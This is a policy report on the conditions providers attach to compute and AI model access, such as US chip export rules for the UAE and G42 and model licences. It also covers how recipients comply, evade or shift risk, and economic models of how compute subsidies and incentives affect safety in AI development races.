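# Conditions on Access to Compute and AI Models, and How They Change Recipients' Risk-Taking

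## Who sets conditions on compute and models, and how a recipient can respond

AI developers train and run their models on compute, meaning chips, data centres and processing time. A few companies and governments control most of the supply, and they seldom provide it without conditions. Finished models are offered for download or as an online service, usually with a list of prohibited uses. In this report, the provider is the government, chip maker, cloud company or AI developer that grants access to compute or models and sets the conditions, and the recipient is the state, company, laboratory or individual programmer that receives access.

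Providers attach conditions to access because they have little other authority over recipients. The United States does not run data centres in Abu Dhabi, for example, but it can decide whether they receive chips. The conditions may not make recipients more careful. A recipient may do what the provider wants, follow the wording of the terms but take its risks elsewhere, cheat, or reject the terms and buy from a rival provider.

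### Four conditions

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, relaxed its rules for the United Arab Emirates. Under the new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American ones can receive the most advanced AI chips without a licence, while other buyers in the country still need one. The two Emirati companies must apply again to keep this privilege unless they become US companies by 6 April 2027. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) named them as G42, a state-backed AI company, and its cloud division Core42. American export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and could not tell whether registering in a US state would satisfy it or whether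 G42 would have to sell a majority stake.

Publicly funded computing time comes with lighter conditions. EuroHPC JU, the European body that allocates time on a network of supercomputers, charges nothing for the time it awards through its access calls. Users of its AI sites generally agree in return to acknowledge the machine in their publications, help with events that publicise the work, and file a report. The general terms of LUMI (2026), a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, also restrict users to the work for which the centre granted the account.

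Model developers also set conditions. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offers Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, but requires the model's largest commercial users to display its name. Anthropic offers its Claude models as hosted models, which means they stay on its own and its partners' systems. It refused to let the US military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

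A company can be both a recipient and a provider. Microsoft had to meet what its president, Brad Smith, called "very strict conditions" from the US government before it could use advanced chips in the UAE, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. Microsoft also sets its own terms for the customers who rent those chips, and some of the care the US government wants will happen only if Microsoft requires it of them.

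### Export licences and model licences

The word "licence" refers to two different instruments. An export licence is a government's permission to ship controlled goods to a given buyer or country. It rests on public law, so an exporter that ships without one commits an offence even if the buyer and seller agree to the sale. The controls still apply after export, so a buyer who wants to pass the chips on may also need permission. A model licence is a private document in which a developer lets others use or modify its model on stated terms. If a user breaks those terms, the developer can end the permission and go to court, and the state is involved only through the courts.

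A start-up in Malaysia that buys Nvidia chips today and runs Kimi K2.5 on them faces conditions from both the US government and Moonshot, the model's developer. Its supplier needs a US export licence for the chips, and the start-up accepts Moonshot's terms when it downloads the model. Neither the US government nor Moonshot can waive the other's conditions.

In January 2025, the US government tried to bring models under export licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced closed models. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework, and it removed the weights control in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes. Chip licensing still includes a related restriction on models. Under BIS's *Revision to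 License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that exports Nvidia's H200 to China must verify that cloud firms there will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users.

### What providers ask for

Most conditions on compute require security, limits on use, reports, or money, often in combination. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and its Saudi rival Humain, allotting each company chips equal in power to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. It made the sales contingent on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not disclose the details. G42 later volunteered further measures. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reported that the company intended to track its chips cryptographically and verify who uses them, and that a US official praised this arrangement to Congress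 as a possible model for others.

Some conditions require recipients to spend money. Mondaq (2026) describes a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that licences to supply the UAE obliged the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, and says the same term would double the price of chips for other countries. That overstates the burden, because a buyer who invests in an American data centre owns part of it, whereas a buyer who pays a tariff gets no asset in return. In March 2026, US officials were considering whether to ask for such investment, or for security guarantees, from foreign buyers of large numbers of chips in general, according to The Business Times' *US mulls new rules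 for AI chip exports*. Providers can also ask for credit in return for access, as EuroHPC does when it asks users for an acknowledgement and Moonshot does when it asks for its name on the screen.

The clause about G42's nationality concerns who owns and controls the recipient, so it doesn't fit well under any of these headings. A company could satisfy it without changing how it guards or uses its chips.

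Few of the conditions on compute now in force target the safety of AI development. None of those described above requires a recipient to evaluate a model before release, fund safety research, or hold back a system that fails its tests. Most aim either to prevent diversion, meaning that chips or their use reach someone the provider wants to exclude, or to secure a commercial return. For example, BIS issued its November 2026 rule on data centres, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, to stop "certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power" against US interests, as quoted by Holland & Knight. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule is aimed mainly at companies in China and other restricted countries that rent large amounts of compute in third countries.

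*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, lists tying access to safety among the geopolitical motives for possible schemes to share AI's benefits abroad. A leading state could offer access to countries that adopt common governance frameworks, and so draw them into international safety standards. Of the four conditions above, Anthropic's is the closest to a safety condition in the ordinary sense, but it covers only what customers do with a finished model, not their own development work.

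### Timing and sanctions

Some conditions apply only before the recipient gets access. For example, an independent laboratory must check a shipment of H200s before it leaves the United States. The laboratory tests the chips' performance, so once they pass, the buyer has nothing more to do to meet this condition. Other conditions last as long as the recipient has access.

The November 2026 rule is the most ambitious continuing condition on compute so far. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the centre gives or will give certain companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips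 Abroad* (2026), citing a calculation from TechCrunch, puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sites that pool their resources count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a tenant's computing across them.

The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre later takes on such a tenant, its operator needs authorisation for chips it has already installed, and that centres that already had such tenants got 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the hardware, even though the chips have not moved.

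What a provider can threaten depends a good deal on whether the chips have shipped. Before shipment it can withhold them, but afterwards the obvious threat is to restrict future orders. Operators that continue without a licence face "future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions and blacklisting in response to countries that tolerate evasion. Threatening future orders has little force against an operator that already has all the chips it needs for some years.

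It may be weaker still if the legal basis is unsound. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. BIS also backed a bill that would give it the power to regulate such sales, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

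A provider has the most power to enforce its conditions when it hosts a model and the least when people can download it. Anthropic, for example, can immediately cut off a customer of a model it hosts. Moonshot cannot retrieve a model that people have already downloaded, so it can enforce its conditions only through the courts.

### The four responses

An operator planning a data centre in Spain might have a Chinese-owned company ready to rent 1,000 H100 chips, which is above the threshold.

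It can comply: its supplier applies for the licence, or the operator turns the tenant away.

A recipient can shift risk, which means meeting the condition as written while taking more risk in something the condition does not cover. After losing the Chinese tenant, the operator might fill the empty racks with other developers and ask them only who owns them. One of these developers might be training a system that nobody will test before release. The operator would have followed the rule, but the world may be no safer.

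A recipient can evade a condition by breaking it while keeping the access. For example, a front company might sign the lease while the operator assures its supplier that the tenant has no Chinese parent. Evasion differs from avoidance, which is the lawful use of a gap in the rule. An operator that rents its tenant only 700 chips, and so stays under the threshold, is avoiding the rule.

A data-centre operator can also refuse the conditions and equip its data hall with Chinese chips instead of American ones. Refusal sometimes grows into backlash, meaning open resistance such as retaliation, litigation or pressure for repeal. Governments are better placed to resist in these ways than data-centre operators are.

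Operators that comply, shift risk or evade are hard for Washington to tell apart, because all of them have accepted the terms and filed similar paperwork. Only refusal is immediately visible. A provider that judges its conditions by how many recipients sign up will therefore learn very little about what they do next.

### The recipient's calculation

A simple comparison shows when each course pays. Let access be worth *v* to the recipient, and let complying with the condition cost *c*. If the recipient does without the access, the best it can get is *w*, its outside option. If it takes the access and breaks the condition, the provider detects this with probability *p*, and the recipient then loses *L*, which covers fines, lost reputation and any access that the provider withdraws. Then:

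- complying yields *v* − *c*
- breaching yields *v* − *pL*, on average
- refusing yields *w*

This example uses *v* = 100, *w* = 70 and *L* = 100. The numbers are made up to illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of any real buyer's position.

| Chance of detection (*p*) | Cost of complying (*c*) | Comply | Breach | Refuse | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 80 | 90 | 70 | Breach |
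| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 70 | Comply |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 | Refuse |
| 0.1 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 70 | Breach |

Complying is the recipient's best option only while *c* is smaller than both the expected penalty, *pL*, and the advantage of access over the alternative, *v* − *w*. This limits how much a provider can ask. In this example, *v* − *w* is 30. If the probability of detection, *p*, is 0.1, the expected penalty is 10, so a recipient that cares only about the payoff will comply with a condition that reduces its payoff by up to 10 and cheat on a more demanding one. If *p* is 0.5, the limit rises to 30, because the recipient would rather leave than accept a more demanding condition. Raising *p* above 0.3 therefore does not let the provider ask for more.

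Recipients differ in whether they are willing to cheat, and this changes the choice in the last row of the table. A recipient that won't cheat leaves, because it gets 70 by leaving and only 60 by staying. Cheating raises the value of staying to 90, so a recipient willing to cheat stays.

Suppose there are a hundred recipients, half of them unwilling to cheat, and detection stays at 0.1. If a condition costs 5, all hundred comply, since even the unscrupulous get more by complying (95) than by breaching (90). If it costs 20, the scrupulous fifty still comply, but the rest cheat. At 40, the scrupulous fifty leave, so the provider, which presumably tightened its terms to make things safer, now supplies only recipients who are in breach. Economists call this adverse selection, which also occurs in insurance and credit. It happens whenever a condition costs more than the access adds but the expected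 penalty is less than the access adds. Better detection prevents this. At *p* = 0.5, the cheats would get only 50 by staying, so they leave too.

How much this matters for AI safety depends on whether firms that deceive US officials are also careless about testing their models, which the arithmetic leaves out. A firm that hides a tenant's ownership may still test its models scrupulously, and a firm that reports ownership honestly may test them carelessly. If deception and careless testing do go together, a harsh and poorly policed condition directs compute to the least careful firms; otherwise it undermines only the export rule. The calculation also doesn't count shifting risk as a separate response. Shifting risk leaves the recipient at least as well off as complying, because the recipient saves or earns something on the side, and detection doesn't deter it because there is no breach to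 detect.

Conditions differ a great deal in *p*. A government can see whether a tariff has been paid more easily than it can see what a tenant is computing on rented chips. BIS has tried to make up for this by presuming that an exporter knows of a violation if a data centre will not or cannot supply enough information about its customers. A recipient can also raise *p* itself, as G42 has offered to do by tracking its own chips. A company that doesn't intend to cheat loses little by agreeing to close monitoring, while one that does would lose what it hoped to gain by cheating. Such an offer is therefore some evidence of good faith, provided G42 builds the tracking and it works.

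Providers and their critics disagree most about the outside option. Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against the Biden administration's chip rules on the ground that they would push allies towards Chinese suppliers, which implies that *w* is high. Clare and colleagues note that open models have had hundreds of millions of downloads across more than 150 countries and that prices for hosted ones are falling fast. This raises *w* for anyone who only wants to use AI, but much less for someone who needs tens of thousands of top-end chips. They also warn that shared access can breed dependence, which the supplying state may later exploit. G42 may be experiencing this. Some years ago it promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for its partnership with Microsoft. It therefore has less to fall back on if its owners decide that keeping G42 Emirati matters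 more to them than the chips.

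## Whether access to compute makes a developer more or less cautious

None of the conditions on compute described above obliges a recipient to develop AI more safely, but several researchers have proposed that providers ask for this. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues compare access tied to international safety agreements with Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. Recipients might have to accept audits, follow safety protocols and file reports, and cloud companies could classify their users' workloads to check that nobody trains a high-risk model on shared machines. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) want to share AI's gains "under conditions of safety", and combine transfers of money and technology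 with measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests that governments could require risk assessments, advance approval and reports on data-centre use, and that an international agency could harmonise and monitor their rules.

Under any of these bargains, the recipient would make a safety commitment and get more compute, which may change its behaviour whatever it has promised. A developer with more chips can do more safety research, but it can also build a more dangerous system, and its rivals may neglect safety to keep up. Dennis and colleagues themselves worry that extra developers near the frontier would put everyone under more pressure to skip tests. If compute alone makes developers less careful, the safety commitment has to more than offset that to reduce risk.

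Work on this question is almost entirely theoretical. Researchers have modelled developers competing for a prize and calculated what those developers would do if compute became cheaper or a rival slowed down. These models don't show what real recipients of compute have done.

### A model of compute and safety

In 2016 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of this kind, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. The developer with the highest score wins the race, and each can raise its score by skimping on safety, which encourages the others to do the same. Developers in that model cannot buy more capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let them buy it in the form of compute. Each developer buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between safety (*x* units) and performance (*y* units), with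 these results:

- performance = *B* × *y*^β
- odds of safety = *A* × *x*^α ÷ performance^θ

Odds of 4 mean that a safe outcome is four times as likely as a disaster, a probability of 80 per cent. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how well each kind of work scales with compute. If both are 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its output. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer does more safety work. θ can also be negative, for instance if customers will buy only safe products, as may be true of self-driving cars.

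The developers then compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of the total performance, so a developer with three times its only rival's performance wins three times in four. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer pays a cost *d*. With σ as the probability that there is no disaster, a developer's expected payoff is:

*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*)

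In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so if two developers each have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one, the chance that both avoid it is 64 per cent. Jensen and colleagues also solve a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster. In both versions, a developer that moves compute from safety to performance improves its own chance of winning, while its rivals bear part of the added risk.

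Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Their introduction reverses this condition, but their abstract, formal claim and equations are consistent with it. This is because a developer's odds of safety rise with its compute spent on safety, raised to the power α, and fall with its compute spent on performance, raised to the power θβ. Multiplying both amounts by *k* therefore changes the odds by a factor of *k*^(α − θβ).

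Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and a developer starts with odds of 4. The second and third columns of the table show what happens if the developer quadruples all its compute. The last column shows how much more safety compute it would need to keep its odds at 4 after quadrupling its performance compute.

| θ | Odds of safety after quadrupling all compute | Probability of safety | Safety compute needed to keep odds at 4 |
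|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 5.7 | 85% | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 4 times as much |
| 2 | 2 | 67% | 16 times as much |

This arithmetic scales both uses of compute in proportion, so it does not give a new equilibrium. Real developers would change the split when the price fell, and then respond to one another's changes. Jensen and colleagues calculated those responses numerically until no developer wanted to change its plan, and the same threshold held. They could not prove the result algebraically, but they checked it, like their other claims, at a finite number of parameter settings. They describe the claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior".

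The proportional case describes one kind of condition fairly well. Suppose a provider gives out compute on the condition that recipients spend a fixed share of it on safety. If θ is 2 and a recipient's compute quadruples, its odds of safety halve, even if it keeps to the required share and so does four times as much safety work. A developer that began with 5 per cent of its compute on safety would have to raise that share to about 17 per cent to quadruple its performance compute without lowering its odds of safety. A fixed share is therefore a weak condition for a fast-growing recipient, and it is weaker still if the provider's support replaces safety work that the recipient would have paid for anyway.

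If θ is below the threshold, cheap compute makes developers safer even with no conditions on access. If θ is above it, even a tariff with no safety purpose would make developers more careful, provided it raised the price for all of them. Nobody knows which case applies. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that language models trained to be helpful and ones trained to be harmless improve at similar rates as they get larger. Because that finding concerns how chatbots of the time answered requests, it is weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would stay under control.

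### Which developer to subsidise

Providers rarely charge everyone the same price. Cloud companies give discounts to favoured AI developers, and public computing centres choose among applicants. Jensen and colleagues therefore also consider a provider that subsidises one developer but not its rival.

A very large subsidy makes the outcome almost certainly safe, as long as developers lose something in a disaster. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rival can barely compete, so it can use its cheap compute for safety. A smaller subsidy may reduce safety. Unless θ is quite low, safety first falls as one developer's price drops and recovers only when the price becomes very low. The recovery also depends on the prize having a fixed size. A developer that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake, or wanted it sooner, might keep using its compute for performance even after its rivals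 had fallen behind. Concentrating compute in one company would also give it a great deal of power, which the model does not count as a harm.

When one developer is better at turning compute into performance, whether to help it depends on θ. If θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and widening the gap mainly pushes the weaker one to neglect it. The provider then does better to help the weaker developer, at least if either developer can cause the disaster. If θ is high, competition between near-equals is more dangerous, and subsidising the stronger developer eases some of the pressure on it. In an example from Jensen and colleagues, one developer is twice as productive as the other and a subsidy halves the price of compute. The best policy is to subsidise only the stronger developer when θ is moderately high, and neither developer when θ is very high.

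In the model, giving compute to the more careful developer reliably improves safety only if the developers differ a great deal and "careful" has a particular meaning. Jensen and colleagues first define a careful developer as one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. In their example, one developer correctly estimates how much safety its compute will produce and the other overestimates it. A provider concerned with safety should help the first developer if the overestimate is very large, but helping the overconfident one may be safer if the overestimate is modest. Even the result for large differences requires that only the winner can cause a disaster.

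In an appendix, they instead define the more careful developer as the one that expects a disaster to be more costly. In one example, the careful developer expects a disaster to be twice as costly as its rival expects, and subsidizing the less careful developer produces more safety at every value of θ they plot. In another, where safety work is more productive and performance work is less productive, the careful developer is the better one to subsidize once θ is high enough.

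Subsidising compute for the more careful developer can make a disaster more likely, because its rival, which worries less about disaster, moves compute from safety to performance to catch up. With invented numbers, the careful developer's chance of avoiding a disaster might rise from 80 to 85 per cent while its rival's falls from 70 to 60. The chance that both avoid one then drops from 56 to 51 per cent. If the provider subsidises the less careful developer instead, that developer is under less pressure to compete, and the careful one will not sacrifice much safety to keep up.

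This result is a problem for any scheme that reserves compute for applicants with good safety practices. Several leading laboratories have published safety frameworks, and they probably differ by degrees, which is when the model gives the least support for favouring the better one. The result should be treated with caution, however, because developers in the model choose once, cannot leave the race, and know everything about each other. They also value performance for the prize it may bring and safety only because a disaster would harm them, so a developer that cared about safety for its own sake would behave differently.

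Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax the assumption of full knowledge in a model of states racing for a military technology. They find that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on what the states learn about the gap between them. If the same holds for AI developers, requiring recipients to report their capabilities could change how much risk they take, even if there are no other requirements.

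More importantly, the subsidies in Jensen and colleagues' model are unconditional. Jensen and colleagues leave for future work a contract in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper compute, the bargain Dennis and colleagues have in mind. A commitment that the provider could verify might prevent the subsidised developer from cutting corners, but it would not bind the rival, whose reaction causes the harm in the examples above.

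### Rewards and punishments

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies incentives that depend on how a developer behaves. It models a race in which each developer is either safe or unsafe in each round. Being safe costs money, while being unsafe costs nothing and lets the developer move faster by a factor of *s*. The race lasts many rounds, and its prize is far larger than anything the developers earn along the way. An unsafe winner has some probability of losing everything. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most, so unsafe behavior can spread even if everyone would be better off without it.

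When *s* = 1.5, two unsafe developers split the prize just as two safe ones would, but reach it one and a half times as fast. They therefore do better than a safe pair if their chance of keeping the prize is above two-thirds, which means a risk of disaster below 33 per cent. But each developer has an incentive to be unsafe at much higher risks. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, being unsafe pays better until the risk reaches about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe development spreads even though the developers would be better off if all were safe.

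Han and colleagues then let safe developers intervene. A safe developer can slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or speed up one that was safe by sharing staff or knowledge. Either intervention also slows the safe developer somewhat. These interventions resemble withholding compute from careless developers and granting it to careful ones.

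In the range where individual and collective interests conflict, punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour at least as much as reward does. Reward does better only when it is expensive but its effect is much larger than its cost. Below 33 per cent, reward is the better option, because effective punishment discourages fast development that would have left the developers better off, while reward does not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and that strong sanctions suit technologies already known to be dangerous.

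That advice depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the reckless developer. If it also harmed rivals or the public, unsafe development would stop being worthwhile for society at a lower risk than 33 per cent, and there would be less reason to fear over-regulation. The model also assumes that a safe developer carries no risk of disaster however fast it moves, so speeding it up does no harm. But under Jensen and colleagues' assumptions, extra compute can make a careful developer more dangerous because its system becomes more capable. The case for rewarding good conduct with compute therefore depends on Han and colleagues' assumption about safe developers being roughly right. The case for rewarding it with money or access to a finished model depends on that assumption less.

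The sanctions in this model come from competitors, who observe perfectly what a rival did in the last round and slow themselves down to punish it. A government or chip maker that withholds compute does not fall behind in the race, though the chip maker may lose sales, and it often cannot see whether a developer has been careful. Developers in the main analysis also stick to one strategy throughout the race, which real people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a laboratory game in which participants took account of their opponent's earlier choices and their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants were not AI developers, and the game was much simpler than the business. Still, the result suggests that withholding compute could backfire if a developer that loses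 access and falls behind tries to catch up by testing less.

A provider also cannot assume that developers will slow down on their own once AI becomes dangerous enough. In Han and colleagues' model, they do so when the risk is above 78 per cent. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a different case, in which a firm that stops advancing is still exposed to danger from the technology it already has. In that case, a uniformly higher level of danger prolongs the race, because firms that already face severe risk have less of a future to protect and so lose less by taking on a little more. They hold back when they expect further advances to increase the danger.

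### Paying a rival to leave the race

A provider could also offer access on the condition that the developer stops competing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two rivals, a leader and a laggard, in a race that endangers others as well as themselves. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard promises not to pursue one particular technology. The paper shows that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, meaning that neither side gains by breaking it and no outside authority has to police it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civil nuclear technology and inspects them for weapons work.

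As Jensen and colleagues summarise the result, the leader has a reason to share under the pact only if the two rivals are not too close in capability. A laggard with a good chance of winning would want a great deal in return for giving up the race, and whatever it received might help it win if it changed its mind. Dennis and colleagues raise a similar concern about benefit sharing in general, which is that technology that narrows the gap may draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

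Compute seems poorly suited to this bargain, because a laggard that receives chips can use them to build a rival frontier system, which it cannot easily do with medical software or a finished model. Jensen and colleagues note the same difficulty, that compute bought for safety can also be used to improve performance. Rented compute suits the bargain better because the leader can end the lease.

Dennis and colleagues argue that the laggard will give up its own programme only if it trusts the leader to keep providing the benefits, and few institutions can hold a powerful state to such a promise. The laggard also weakens its alternatives to the deal by signing, as G42 did when it promised to stop buying Chinese equipment.

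### Safety spending and speed

Jensen and colleagues' model has developers compete through performance and leaves out time. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the danger comes largely from how fast developers move. Gan models three laboratories over a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous, so a slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out what all three have at stake.

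Laboratories hurry because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. In the calibration, a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. Each laboratory also considers only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds for the industry. A racing laboratory would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the industry's cumulative hazard by about 0.083. For scale, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Of the 0.083, 0.0025 reflects ordinary impatience, 0.005 the hazard that falls on the other laboratories, and 0.075 the contest for the prize. If one rule set the pace for all three, no laboratory would gain a lead by hurrying, and a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

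Gan uses these figures to compare several policies. In the table, "slow down" means that laboratories use a smaller share of their compute for capability research.

| What the laboratories do | Share of compute on safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 5% | 75.0% |
| All three race but must spend more on safety | 25% | 53.6% |
| One slows down almost completely and the others respond | 5% | 57% |
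| All three slow down, delaying the end of the period by at most a year | 5% | 47% |
| All three slow down to the pace that maximises their joint payoff | 5% | 6% |
| All three slow down in this way and spend more on safety | 25% | 4.1% |

The second row is the closest to a safety condition on compute. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, five times the baseline, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent. The same spending at a coordinated speed would reduce it to 4.1 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the laboratories respond to the requirement by moving faster. Safety research makes each step less dangerous, so moving faster adds less risk, and they raise the share of compute that they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. Similarly, if safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the probability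 of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 per cent, but it would fall to 63 per cent if the laboratories did not speed up.

This response is so large partly because Gan's model leaves revenue from customers out of a laboratory's payoff. A laboratory in the model can therefore use 25 per cent of its compute for safety and 75 per cent for capability research, leaving none for customers. Real laboratories need that revenue and could not speed up so much, so a safety requirement might work better than the table suggests.

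To reach the coordinated result, the laboratories cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of their compute and stretch an 18-month period to 69 months. Companies and governments would probably not accept that. If they would tolerate a delay of at most a year, the probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent, not far below the 53.6 per cent under the safety requirement with no limit on speed. The comparison with 4.1 per cent therefore overstates the case against safety requirements.

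A condition reduces risk much less when it binds only one laboratory. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the coordinated level, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction from binding all three. In a starker case from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms start level and one of them races. The other cannot reduce the hazard at all by holding back, because the hazard depends on the firm in front. A cloud company that imposes strict terms on its customers while their competitors rent elsewhere is in much the same position.

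A provider that gives a new developer access to compute may add a competitor at the frontier. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. It rises because each newcomer is another rival from whom the prize can be won, and because each laboratory takes account of a smaller fraction of the hazard it creates. This result supports the worry of Dennis and colleagues about crowding at the frontier, though it would not apply to a hospital or university that uses shared compute for ordinary applications.

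A provider could also, in principle, require laboratories to publish their capability findings immediately as a condition of access, which might remove the reason to race. In the model, if every laboratory did this, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan warns that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that publication would also inform foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

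All these percentages depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. When he starts from a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe instead, coordination reduces it to 3.8 per cent, so coordination still helps but there is much less to gain from it. He also assumes that each laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever it does, and that the pace of safety learning depends on the share of compute spent on it, not the amount. Providers therefore cannot grant or withhold compute in his model, and extra compute would speed up capability research but not safety research. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety work also benefits from extra compute, so in their model cheaper compute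 can make developers safer.

If Gan is roughly right about the contest, conditions on compute will improve safety most when they limit speed and when the provider supplies every serious competitor. A voluntary agreement on speed would not hold in his model, because each laboratory would gain by accelerating while the others kept to it. A dominant chip maker, or a government that controls its exports, could impose such a limit on everyone more easily than any developer could. Either would still have to detect a laboratory that quietly moved compute from serving customers to capability research, which is harder than counting shipped chips.

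## How recipients who accept conditions move risk elsewhere

The laboratories in Gan's model met the safety requirement but offset part of its benefit by moving faster. Even without a rival, a recipient can reduce a condition's benefit by meeting it with work it was already doing, or by taking risks in a form that the provider doesn't measure.

### Earmarked compute

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 10 of them for safety research. A government grants it 50 more, on condition that it uses 10 of the new units for safety research. The laboratory can move its existing safety projects onto the government's machines and use the 10 units this frees for other work. It then still uses 10 units for safety research, but has 140 for other work, up from 90. An inspector who checks only the government's machines will find that the laboratory has met the condition.

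Economists call resources like this fungible, meaning that one unit can stand in for another. An earmark changes behaviour only if it exceeds what the recipient would have spent on that purpose anyway. If the government had reserved 30 of its 50 units for safety, the laboratory would have had to add 20.

A provider can stop a recipient from moving risk elsewhere by setting terms for the whole laboratory instead of for the grant. It can require the laboratory to do more safety work than a baseline, such as last year's amount, or to devote a share of its total compute to safety. To check either one, the provider needs to see much more of what the laboratory does.

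| Condition | Least the laboratory must spend on safety | Left for other work | What the provider must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 10 of the 50 granted units on safety | 10 | 140 | Use of the granted compute |
| Spend 10 units more on safety than last year | 20 | 130 | All safety work, this year and last |
| Spend 10 per cent of all compute on safety | 15 | 135 | All safety work and all compute, whoever supplied it |

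Requiring a laboratory to add safety work beyond a baseline favours laboratories that did little before. A laboratory that expects the grant can postpone safety work for a year and then "add" it, and one that had already planned to double its safety work can comply without changing its plans. Requiring a fixed share of compute for safety avoids these problems, but the provider has to know about every chip the laboratory uses, including those it rents elsewhere, perhaps through a subsidiary, and a cloud company sees only its own machines. A fixed share may also be too little for a laboratory that is growing fast, as Jensen and colleagues' model implies.

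Both wordings need a definition of safety research. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and also easier to sell, so a laboratory could relabel ordinary product work as safety research and satisfy either wording without running any new experiments.

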